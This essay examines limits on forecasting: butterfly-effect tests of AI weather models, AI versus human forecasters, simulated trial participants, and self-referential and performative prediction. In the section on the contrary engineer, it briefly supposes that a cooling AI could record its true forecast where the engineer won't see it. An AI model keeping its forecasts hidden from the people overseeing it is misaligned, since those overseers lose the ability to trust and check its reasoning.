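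The forecasts fitted to 14 days of weather remained more accurate than ordinary ones until about day 30, even though the search had not used the weather after day 14. This later accuracy need not reflect real foresight. The search had kept the forecasts close to the real weather through day 14, so they began the third week from an unusually accurate state, and any forecast with that advantage would do well for a while.

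### How much of the gain belongs to the atmosphere

Some of the improvement comes from cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes. If the model moves storms east too quickly, for example, starting a storm slightly too far west will improve the forecast even though it makes the starting state less accurate. To check for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the optimized starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its squared error fell by 21 percent at four days, when the benefit was greatest, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse.

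That comparison slightly disadvantages the optimized states. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times, has no input for vertical wind and uses a finer grid, so some of the information was lost. Still, the result reverses that of a 2024 study of a single heatwave, in which Vonich and Hakim found similar gains in both models and concluded that model error was not critical.

Vonich and Hakim also consider whether the search exploits quirks of the network. Researchers can make an image classifier mistake one object for another by changing a picture in ways that people barely notice, and a search over ten million numbers might find similar changes. They think this unlikely because their search reduces error, whereas such attacks increase it. This argument is weak because an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer also reduces an error, the distance between the network's output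 and that answer. Their other arguments are better. The average adjustment makes physical sense, and the search levels off at a similar error in every case, even with ten times as many repetitions. Twelve further cases using a different reanalysis gave similar gains, so the result does not depend on testing GraphCast against the dataset it learned from.

Vonich and Hakim argue that if errors in small eddies ruined every forecast within about two weeks, no starting state would produce a good forecast at 30 days. They suggest that small-scale errors may only weakly affect large weather systems, which may be predictable for at least a month.

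Another possible explanation is that a search given the later weather can use the model's own chaos to find a starting state whose errors happen to offset the disturbances that real eddies caused. The precision the search needed fits this explanation. Beyond 14 days, the adjustments became too fine for ordinary 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and the search had to switch to 64-bit numbers. No weather station measures the air to seven digits, so even if Vonich and Hakim are right about the atmosphere, forecasters would have great difficulty using their finding.

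Published replies have been brief. Beucler and colleagues describe the result as predictability "within AI models" and say that such gradients do not remove the limits set by chaos. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, cite an earlier version of the paper as "an alternative view" and conclude that physics-based models are more reliable on this subject because errors do not grow in AI models as they should.

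### The missing butterfly effect

In 2023 Selz and Craig ran Pangu-Weather from several starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. The differences grew slowly, as they would if small-scale weather had little effect, whereas in a physics-based model differences that small grow extremely fast.

Their 2026 study repeated the test with six AI models. For comparison, they also ran ICON, a German physics-based model, on grids as fine as 2.5 km. All the runs began on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America. At the finest ICON resolution, the energy of the wind differences between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly in rainy areas, and then doubled roughly once a day. Selz and Craig then varied the starting differences from the full size of today's uncertainty down to a thousandth of it, and measured how long the forecasts stayed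 useful. ICON needed too much computing power to run at 2.5 km for this part, so they used grids of 20 km and coarser.

| Model | Early growth of a tiny difference | Limit as the starting error shrinks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICON (physics-based) | Very fast, mostly in rainy areas | 12 to 13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | Slow | None |
| FourCastNet, NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | Slow | None |
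| NeuralGCM on graphics processors | Fast, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| GraphCast | Fast, from numerical noise | 15 to 17 days |
| FourCastNet on graphics processors, GenCast | Slightly faster than normal, from numerical noise | Unclear |

Where the table gives no limit, each tenfold cut in the starting error added the same number of days to the forecast horizon, as in the simple horizon formula for chaos. Some models seem to show a limit, but Selz and Craig trace it to the hardware. AI models usually run on graphics processors, which save time by rounding numbers more coarsely, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny starting differences being tested. When the researchers ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors instead, the fast error growth behind the apparent limit disappeared.

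In AI models, a difference in starting conditions as large as today's real uncertainty grows realistically. Selz and Craig find no sign so far that the missing effect harms everyday forecasts, though they say rare situations, such as widespread thunderstorms over a continent, could be exceptions.

In September 2026, in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues tested four models of a newer kind, designed to produce a range of forecasts: NeuralGCM-ENS, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and GenCast. They compared them with the European Centre's physics-based forecasts. In all four models, errors moved from smaller to larger features over time, as they should. But the researchers conclude that the models do poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth of small-scale errors.

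The evidence for that second conclusion is thin. Chen and colleagues used a single starting date, the same one as Selz and Craig, and relied on each model's own spread of forecasts instead of adding tiny differences to the starting conditions. For features about 400 km across, three of the models began with nearly their maximum spread, so it could not grow quickly. Only NeuralGCM-ENS began with much less, and its spread did not grow as expected.

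### Why coarse data can make a better forecaster

Selz and Craig blame the training data. A reanalysis has errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in their test, so it contains no usable examples of two almost identical atmospheric states drifting apart. Palmer made a similar point about the 2023 test, arguing that errors in the data at small scales are already about as large as they can be, so an AI model has no examples of small errors growing at those scales.

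Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, but they give a different reason, coarse-graining. The data leave out small features, fast changes between snapshots, and some variables altogether, which are the parts of the atmosphere where errors grow fastest. A network trained on such data can learn the average effect of thunderstorms on large weather systems without having to place each storm, so it avoids the errors that come from placing storms wrongly. Coarse-graining would therefore also explain why the forecasts are surprisingly good.

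Their best evidence comes from Lorenz 96, a toy system in which they could control exactly what data the networks received. It has 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, representing small-scale weather. The researchers trained networks of identical design on different versions of the data. Some received only the slow variables, at intervals of ten time steps, while others received every variable at every step. The networks with the coarsest data forecast the slow variables well, but errors in them grew at about an eighth of the true rate. In the networks with complete data, errors grew about as fast as in Lorenz 96 itself, but the forecasts were about seven times worse.

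Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has four versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. They ran each version by itself, without retraining. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, small differences began to grow faster, much as they do in ICON, but the time that forecasts stayed skilful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

Skill may also fall because shorter time steps mean more steps, and each one adds some error. A nine-day forecast takes 9 steps with the 24-hour version and 216 with the 1-hour version. Selz and Craig note that Pangu-Weather's designers intended the shorter steps only for filling gaps between the longer ones, because the shorter steps are less accurate. Lorenz 96 helps separate the two explanations. Networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step, so taking more steps is not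 enough to restore the fast growth.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained networks to run the weather backwards, from today's state to yesterday's. A network trained on ERA5 could reconstruct the weather 6.5 days into the past, while its forward-running counterpart could predict 9.1 days into the future. Reconstructing the past should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about it, and physics-based equations become unstable when a computer runs them in reverse. The networks seem to have learned a system that is smoother and easier to reverse than the real atmosphere. In Lorenz 96, networks given the complete data could not run backwards.

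Selz and Craig emphasize errors in the reanalysis, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same missing growth in networks trained on computer-generated data with no observation errors. That favours the other explanation, coarse-graining, at least as a sufficient cause. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the growth in the 1-hour Pangu-Weather only "butterfly-like", partly because it does not always begin where rain is falling. They also warn that disagreeing with a physics-based model does not prove an AI model wrong, since physics-based models have faults too.

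These results weaken one part of Vonich and Hakim's case, the suggestion that the slow early growth of errors in AI models may reflect the real atmosphere. In Lorenz 96, the true equations are known and errors grow fast, yet a network with coarse data still forecasts well while its errors grow slowly. So good forecasts from GraphCast are not evidence that small errors grow slowly in the atmosphere.

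The trade-off between accuracy and realistic error growth may not be permanent. *WeatherNext 3*, from Google DeepMind, describes a model with hourly output, a surface grid of a tenth of a degree and better medium-range forecasts than competing models. The model also takes in recent satellite data directly, so it depends less on reanalysis. But hourly output does not necessarily mean that the network steps forward an hour at a time, and better forecasts alone would not show that small differences grow realistically in the model.

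### Asking a weather model about a small nudge

To predict how its own action will affect the weather, an agent would have to compare a model run that includes the action with one that does not. It seems reasonable to infer from the experiments above that a model can forecast the weather well and still get this comparison badly wrong. Selz and Craig did not test this directly, since they spread their tiny differences over the whole globe and did not simulate anyone's action.

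Suppose the data centre's cooling AI uses Pangu-Weather to check a change in fan speed. Two runs that differ slightly will stay nearly identical for a long time. If the energy of the difference doubles once a day, it grows by about 40 percent in the first 12 hours, whereas the finest ICON runs suggest growth closer to 100,000-fold. The AI would conclude that the change in fan speed makes no difference to storms over the next few weeks. It would do better to conclude that the change will probably affect storms eventually, in ways nobody can predict.

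If the agent uses GraphCast on a graphics processor, it may make the opposite mistake. The two runs will soon differ, largely because of rounding errors, and the agent could attribute the difference to its fans. To guard against this, it can run the model twice from exactly the same state and check whether the results match.

Ordinary forecast scores would not reveal either mistake. They compare one forecast with the weather that followed, and the errors in the forecast's starting state are far larger than the effect of a fan. Scoring a predicted difference between acting and not acting would require observing both outcomes, and only one occurs. An agent could instead use a physics-based model with realistic error growth, though this would take much more computation. That would correct its estimate of how quickly a small disturbance spreads, but the agent still could not predict which storms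 would change.

The agent would conclude that the fan adjustment does not change the odds of rain, which is probably correct, though its reason would be wrong. The effects of lasting changes, such as years of waste heat, are harder to predict. Beucler and colleagues argue that an AI model can be trusted to predict responses to such changes only if each outside influence is a separate input that can vary independently, and if researchers have tested the model on conditions outside the historical record. A network with no input for waste heat cannot directly represent a change in it, however well it forecasts tomorrow's temperature. Beucler and colleagues also report that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which are often the outcomes an agent would most want to avoid. Better data and better models can reduce both errors.

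## How well AI forecasts human affairs

Many side effects of an AI's actions depend on what people do. If a data centre warms a street, the harm depends on who works outdoors, who can afford air conditioning and whether anyone complains to the city. To foresee such effects, an AI has to forecast human behaviour, and nobody has equations for society like the ones meteorologists use for the atmosphere.

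AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds that human behavior can be chaotic or non-chaotic at almost every scale. Single neurons and traffic can both behave chaotically, but researchers disagree about whether the normal electrical activity of the whole brain is chaotic. Since nobody can calculate a Lyapunov exponent for a city, social scientists have to use experiments to look for the limits of prediction.

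### Eight copies of a music market

Music Lab is the closest thing to a twin experiment with people. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so they differed only in who arrived and what those people happened to choose.

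Different songs became hits in different worlds. The researchers measured each song's appeal by its downloads in the independent group. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. A forecaster could not have predicted this difference by studying the songs more closely, because both worlds had the same songs.

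In all eight worlds, showing download counts made popular songs more popular, and unpopular ones less popular, than they were in the independent group. The designer of a music site could therefore predict that showing the counts would make hits bigger, but not which songs would become hits.

### What 160 teams could not predict

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well researchers could predict individual lives. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The 160 teams received up to 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, and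 whether the family was evicted, the main caregiver was laid off or the caregiver took part in job training. The teams could train their models on the outcomes of half the families, and the organizers scored the predictions for families whose outcomes they had withheld.

The score was

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

so a perfect model would score 1 and a useless one 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only 11 percent smaller than predicting the average, since √0.8 is 0.89. The best models were also only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

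To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They combined the interviews with a standard way of splitting up the expected error:

expected squared error = Var(Y | X) + average of (E[Y | X] − prediction)²

Here Y is the outcome and X is everything in the data. The first term is the variation that remains among families whose data look identical, which no model can remove using those data alone. Statisticians call this variation irreducible, but its size depends on the data, and a survey that asked better questions would reduce some of it. Some would still remain, because a survey at age 9 could not record a parent's illness when the child was 13. The last term is learning error, which arises when a model learns from too few cases or uses an unsuitable method.

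The teams used the machine learning of the late 2010s, and a stronger model would probably have less learning error. The challenge therefore shows how little those methods could extract from a large survey, but it doesn't establish how much of a child's future is unpredictable in principle.

### Level with the best human forecasters

AI systems have made much more progress at estimating the odds of public events. ForecastBench is a benchmark of questions about future events, with answers scored once the outcomes are known. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms where people trade or pool forecasts. The basic measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

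In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. On questions from prediction platforms, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

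The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct comparison called FutureEval, in which bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions during the same months. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. The organizers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. They choose the ten bots for the AI team by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are selected.

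Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score against the professionals for each season. Zero would mean equal accuracy.

| Season | AI team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
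| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scale is logarithmic, and a score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means the bots gave the true outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did, such as 57 percent instead of 70. A score of −0.26 is a difference of about a quarter of one percent. With a p-value of 0.935, the summer result is no evidence that either team was better.

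Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In a separate contest, Metaculus's open summer tournament, a bot was leading in late August and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he has since worked with an AI forecasting company.

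### Old human scores and market prices

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the ForecastBench announcement, objects that the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters answered one set of questions once, working largely alone, although research has found they do better in teams. AI systems have since answered different questions, and the benchmark adjusts statistically for difficulty to compare the two. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. FutureEval avoids the problem because its professional forecasters compete every season.

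Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for each question from a prediction platform, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. The system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

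*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, examined this objection and found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Because other people had singled out both before the analysis, Dominus also tested them without the correction, and both then did significantly better than the market price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

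The test was harder than Dominus's summary suggests. It compared forecasts with the price on the day they were due, but the prompt gave a price that was ten days older and somewhat less accurate. Some forecasters who did worse than the newer price may have done better than the one they saw. Still, parity between the best AI system and the superforecasters means that each improved slightly on a forecast that a crowd had already made.

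An agent considering an action usually has no such crowd to consult. For example, no prediction market offers odds on what will happen if a data centre changes its cooling schedule. Without a market price, the agent's forecasts could be much worse. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the market price in the prompt and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering "50 percent" scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. These models lack the search tools and other aids of the leading systems, so the best AI forecasters may depend on prices much less.

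### A shared ceiling or a stage on the way up

AI systems and people may forecast equally well because both have reached the limit set by irreducible uncertainty. Or AI systems may still be improving and only happen to match people now. Scores alone are not enough to tell which is true. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70 percent chance, and 70 of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but someone with better information might have known which 70 would happen.

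The FutureEval results are evidence against a strict version of the ceiling, in which the bots and the professionals both know the best possible odds. If they did, they would give the same forecasts. In spring 2026, the 95 percent interval for the average gap between the two teams ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, which implies that their scores typically differed by about 18 points on a single question. That is nearly as much as the average gap in mid-2025. The professionals won on 64 percent of questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. At least one team must therefore have fallen short of the best possible odds on many questions. The avoidable error could still be small, because modest mistakes in a probability have little effect on the average score.

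*TimeSeek* (2026), which compared ten language models with prediction markets, offers more evidence of room for improvement. Seven of the models beat the market on toss-up questions, where the price was near 50 percent. The best, a Claude model, had a squared error about 30 percent lower than the market's. If those events had been as unpredictable as coin tosses, no forecaster could have beaten a forecast of 50 percent except by luck. Some markets have few traders, so a price near 50 percent can mean that nobody has done much research. The pattern reversed on questions where the price was near 0 or 100 percent. When Claude strongly disagreed with the market, it beat the market 81 percent of the time on toss-ups but only 20 percent of the time on these near-certain questions.

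People and AI systems can also end up equally accurate by making the same mistakes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. Some experts dispute that there is a general problem. But if forecasters keep erring in the same direction, they can reduce that part of their error by correcting for it.

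This evidence suggests that AI forecasting will improve further, at least on questions about the next few months, but not by how much. The AI team's gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784). Progress may be slowing near a ceiling, or one season may be too short to detect it.

Data on accuracy at different lead times (the time between a forecast and the outcome) would help show whether forecasters share a ceiling. Researchers could ask successive models the same questions 90, 30 and 7 days before the answer is known, giving each model only the information available on that date. If newer models did as well at 30 days as older ones did at 7, they would be extending the forecast horizon, much as better weather models have. If successive models and the best human forecasters were equally accurate at each lead time, a shared ceiling would be more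 likely, especially if their individual forecasts also agreed.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plots the accuracy of language models and prediction markets against lead time. Both generally improve as the outcome approaches, but the markets pull ahead in the last hours because they incorporate breaking news faster. A comparison at that stage therefore measures how quickly each finds news more than how well it forecasts.

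Long-range forecasts are harder to study. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April 2026 that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had been settled, mostly short-term ones. Even if an AI matched human forecasters over a few months, that would tell us little about how well it could predict the effects of an action that spread through a society for a decade.

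A simulated world allows a more direct test because researchers can rerun it. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. If researchers replayed a saved game 1,000 times and a city fell in 600 of them, the best possible forecast would be 60 percent, with an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecaster who averaged 0.26 on such questions could improve by only 0.02. Researchers did something similar with real people in Music Lab, but they cannot replay an election.

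### From forecasting events to forecasting effects

As with weather models, an AI that is good at forecasting events may not be good at predicting what an action will change. Alexander distinguishes three kinds of forecast. An ordinary forecast gives the odds of an event, such as a stock market crash. A conditional forecast gives the odds of a crash if the Democrats win the next election. A causal forecast is an estimate of how much a Democratic victory would itself change the odds of a crash.

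Conditional and causal forecasts can differ a great deal. A weak economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a crash could be more likely in years when they win even if their victory does nothing to cause it. An agent that wants to know its own side effects needs the causal forecast. It can try to build one from conditional forecasts by holding other factors fixed, such as the state of the economy before the election. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. This method works only if the agent includes every important factor that affects both the action and the outcome.

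According to Alexander, tests by the Forecasting Research Institute around late 2025 found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters. A new benchmark was some months away. Researchers can also use Freeciv to test conditional forecasts, since they can load a saved game, change one thing and observe what difference it makes.

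Randomized experiments with real people measure the treatment effect, the average difference in outcomes between people who receive an intervention and people who don't. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of US survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and it did similarly well on unpublished studies that it could not have seen in training. The predictions were at least as accurate as human forecasts. The correlations were low for field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings.

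*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a system on 276 field experiments from the economics literature. The system predicted the outcome correctly 78 percent of the time, but it was less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate people making foreign-policy decisions. The simulations matched the direction of the human result in all three experiments with individuals and in five of six comparisons with groups. Knowing the direction of an effect is enough to choose which experiment to run next, but an agent weighing a benefit against a harm also needs to know how large each one is.

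Language models that simulate people have done badly at predicting the size of an effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, to simulate 59,508 participants in a real experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action in 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, the models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, about as much as ordinary regressions did. But they missed the treatment effects by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions.

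Making the simulated answers more realistic sometimes made the predictions of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave Claude examples from similar respondents, its error in predicting the effect on people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The models also linked beliefs and actions too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in GPT's simulated answers. A model that makes this mistake will overestimate how much a persuasive message changes behaviour.

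### Two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can predict people well and still miss what changes their behaviour. The paper uses GPT-4o and four open-weight models to simulate two field experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. In the Swedish data held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points.

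When the researchers trained the four open-weight models on other vaccination experiments and surveys, the models predicted payment effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. When the researchers instead trained them on a pilot sample of a fifth of the trial's participants, the predicted vaccination rates became realistic. The models also usefully predicted which Swedish participants would get vaccinated. But they put the effect of the payment at only 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the 1.6-point difference that happened to appear in the pilot.

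Accurate predictions about individuals can hide an error like this because an intervention usually changes only a few people's behaviour. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that a treatment effect of 5 percentage points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. A model that leaves out the effect completely can therefore score almost as well on an ordinary forecasting test as one that includes it.

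In Ghana, vaccination rates varied greatly between villages, and the models trained on the pilot mostly learned which pilot villages had high rates, which was of little use elsewhere. By chance, the pilot data also suggested that a large cash payment reduced vaccination by 6.9 points, but in the rest of the trial it raised vaccination by 11.2 points.

These trials are weaker evidence against the models than they first appear. Across the five Swedish treatments, the models trained on the pilot had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points, while assuming that no treatment had any effect gave an error of 2.3. But the trial's results were so noisy that chance alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points, so even a perfect forecaster might not have stood out. GPT-4o's prediction for the Swedish payment and one Qwen model's predictions in Ghana came close to the real effects, but both models were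 released after the trials' results came out, and those results may have been in their training data.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) avoids that problem by having models forecast from researchers' published plans, then checking the forecasts against results released after the models' training data ended. Its conclusion is more favourable, finding "considerable scope for forecasts to inform policy and research." It also raises the question of what researchers gain from studies that only modestly change what people already expected. If most effects in a field are small, a forecaster can do well by predicting small effects everywhere, so the study rightly compares the AI forecasts with simple benchmarks. Such a forecaster would still miss the unusually large effects, which an agent most needs to foresee.

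Most of the detailed evidence on simulated participants comes from models well behind the best of late 2026, which may do considerably better. But even a stronger model is limited by the information available to it. Batistoni and colleagues found that researchers in Ghana would have reduced the standard error of their estimated effects by 31 to 41 percent if they had measured the same number of people across all the villages instead of concentrating on 45 of them. Adding simulated participants produced no detectable gain.

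## Forecasts that include the forecaster

An AI that forecasts the effects of its own action is part of what it is forecasting. The people affected may hear the forecast and react to it, and other agents may be trying to predict what the AI will do at the same time.

### An engineer who does the opposite

Take the contrary engineer again, who overrides the cooling AI exactly when it announces that there will be no override. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce this situation to simple algebra. Let P be the forecast and A the engineer's action, with 1 for an override and 0 for none. A correct forecast requires P = A. The engineer makes sure that A = 1 − P. Together these give

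P = 1 − P

which has no solution if P must be 0 or 1. Philosophers and logicians call this kind of reasoning a diagonal argument.

The argument assumes that the engineer learns the forecast before acting and always acts against it. Neither assumption requires free will, or even a person. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes its red light when given the prediction "green", and its green light when given the prediction "red". Such a box is easy to build. More data and faster computers do not help a forecaster predict its behavior, because it acts only after receiving the forecast.

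The argument rules out a guaranteed correct forecast announced to a system that can react to it, but the forecaster may still know what the system will do. Suppose the AI announces "no override" whenever it can find no consistent answer. Everyone can then work out that the engineer will override, and Rummens and Cuypers point out that the forecaster can too. It could record the correct answer where the engineer won't see it.

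Keeping a forecast secret is harder for an agent that acts on it. If the AI expects an override, it may cool the building in advance, and an engineer who hears the fans speed up can guess why. In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven described another way secrecy can fail, in which a contrary person with the same information calculates the forecast independently. An engineer with a copy of the AI's software might do this.

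### Popper, MacKay and Wolpert

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical machine cannot predict all of its own future. One of his reasons was that such a machine cannot contain enough information about itself. Another used Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could answer such mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

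The brain researcher Donald MacKay imagined a scientist who writes a description of what is about to happen in a man's brain and shows it to him. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, concedes that such a description can be accurate for breathing. Reading it may change how fast the man breathes, but the scientist can allow for that and write a description that will be correct once the man has read it. MacKay thought the scientist could not do this for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because believing the description would make it out of date.

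The breathing case suggests the best reply to the diagonal argument. If the action depends on the forecast P through some rule f, the forecaster needs a P for which P = f(P). Rummens and Cuypers regard solvable cases as exceptional, which seems too pessimistic. When the forecast and the action are both yes-or-no, a correct forecast is impossible only if the action is always the opposite of the forecast. In the other three possible cases, the action is always yes, always no, or the same as the forecast.

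David Wolpert's version needs no engineer. In *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), the limit comes from the forecaster being part of the universe it describes, so it holds whatever the laws of physics and however powerful the computer. Any forecaster asked "Will you answer something other than yes to this question?" will be wrong whether it answers yes or no. In a later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017), he calls such proofs "almost trivial" and finds their implications more interesting. An agent can function well without answering that question. Wolpert also rejects the broader claim that a forecast can never account for the forecaster learning it, since control engineers already have methods for doing so.

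These limits also hold when computing time is bounded. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves a version for any deterministic predictor that must finish within a fixed number of steps. In the proof, hardware takes the role of the contrary engineer. An experiment runs the predictor on a description of the experiment itself, then sets a switch to the opposite of the first digit of the predictor's answer.

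### Why most forecasts escape

Astronomers can predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have almost no effect on its orbit. Rummens and Cuypers use this example to explain that forecasting usually works because forecasters can often ignore their own influence. Weather forecasters can do so only for a while, because the heat from their computers will eventually change the weather. An exact weather forecast for next year would have to include the effects of the calculation that produced it, though a forecast of average rainfall would not.

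Ismael adds that no forecaster inside the universe can have all the information a perfect forecast requires. To be certain what will happen here one second from now, it would need to know the present state of everything within about 300,000 km, the distance light travels in a second. Signals showing the present state of distant places have not reached it yet. This limit hardly matters when the task is cooling a building.

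An agent's own choices are also hard to forecast. According to *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, every general-purpose predictor is too slow for certain tasks, including predicting its own actions. An agent comparing two fan speeds needs to know what would follow from each, but it doesn't need to predict which it will choose. Predicting its later choices matters more, because the effect of today's fan speed depends on what the agent does tomorrow. It can avoid part of this problem by adopting a rule for tomorrow and forecasting the rule's effects.

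### When an announcement changes the odds

Forecasts often influence people without provoking outright defiance. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

Suppose an AI announces the probability p that the local power grid will be overloaded tomorrow afternoon. The higher the announced risk, the more electricity people save, and the true probability becomes 0.8 − 0.6p. If the AI announces 80 percent, the true risk falls to 0.8 − 0.48 = 32 percent, so the announcement was much too high. If it announces 32 percent, people save less and the risk is 61 percent. To be right, the AI needs

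p = 0.8 − 0.6p

so 1.6p = 0.8, and p = 0.5. No other announcement is self-consistent.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if its predictions are calibrated to the outcomes that follow from acting on them. They study when a model reaches this point through retraining, which means repeatedly fitting it to data that its own predictions helped produce. In the grid example, an AI that always announces the last observed risk would go from 80 percent to 32, 61, 44 and 54, with each error 60 percent as large as the one before, and would settle at 50 percent.

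If the crowd reacts more sharply to the forecast, repeated updating can fail to settle. Suppose the risk is 1.25 − 1.5p, where p is the forecast and the result is kept between 0 and 1. The self-consistent forecast is still 50 percent, but an AI that starts at 60 percent and uses each resulting risk as its next forecast goes to 35, 73, 16 and 100 percent, then alternates between 0 and 100. If it knew the formula, it could solve for 50 percent immediately.

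A self-consistent probability exists whenever the true probability changes continuously with the announced one. On a graph of the true probability against the announced one, a continuous curve that runs from an announcement of 0 to an announcement of 1 must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. The contrary engineer's curve jumps past the diagonal, because the engineer always overrides if the announced chance is below half and never otherwise. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that performative prediction relies on smoothness assumptions about how people respond. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a city of electricity users, who react at many different levels of risk, but not for one stubborn engineer.

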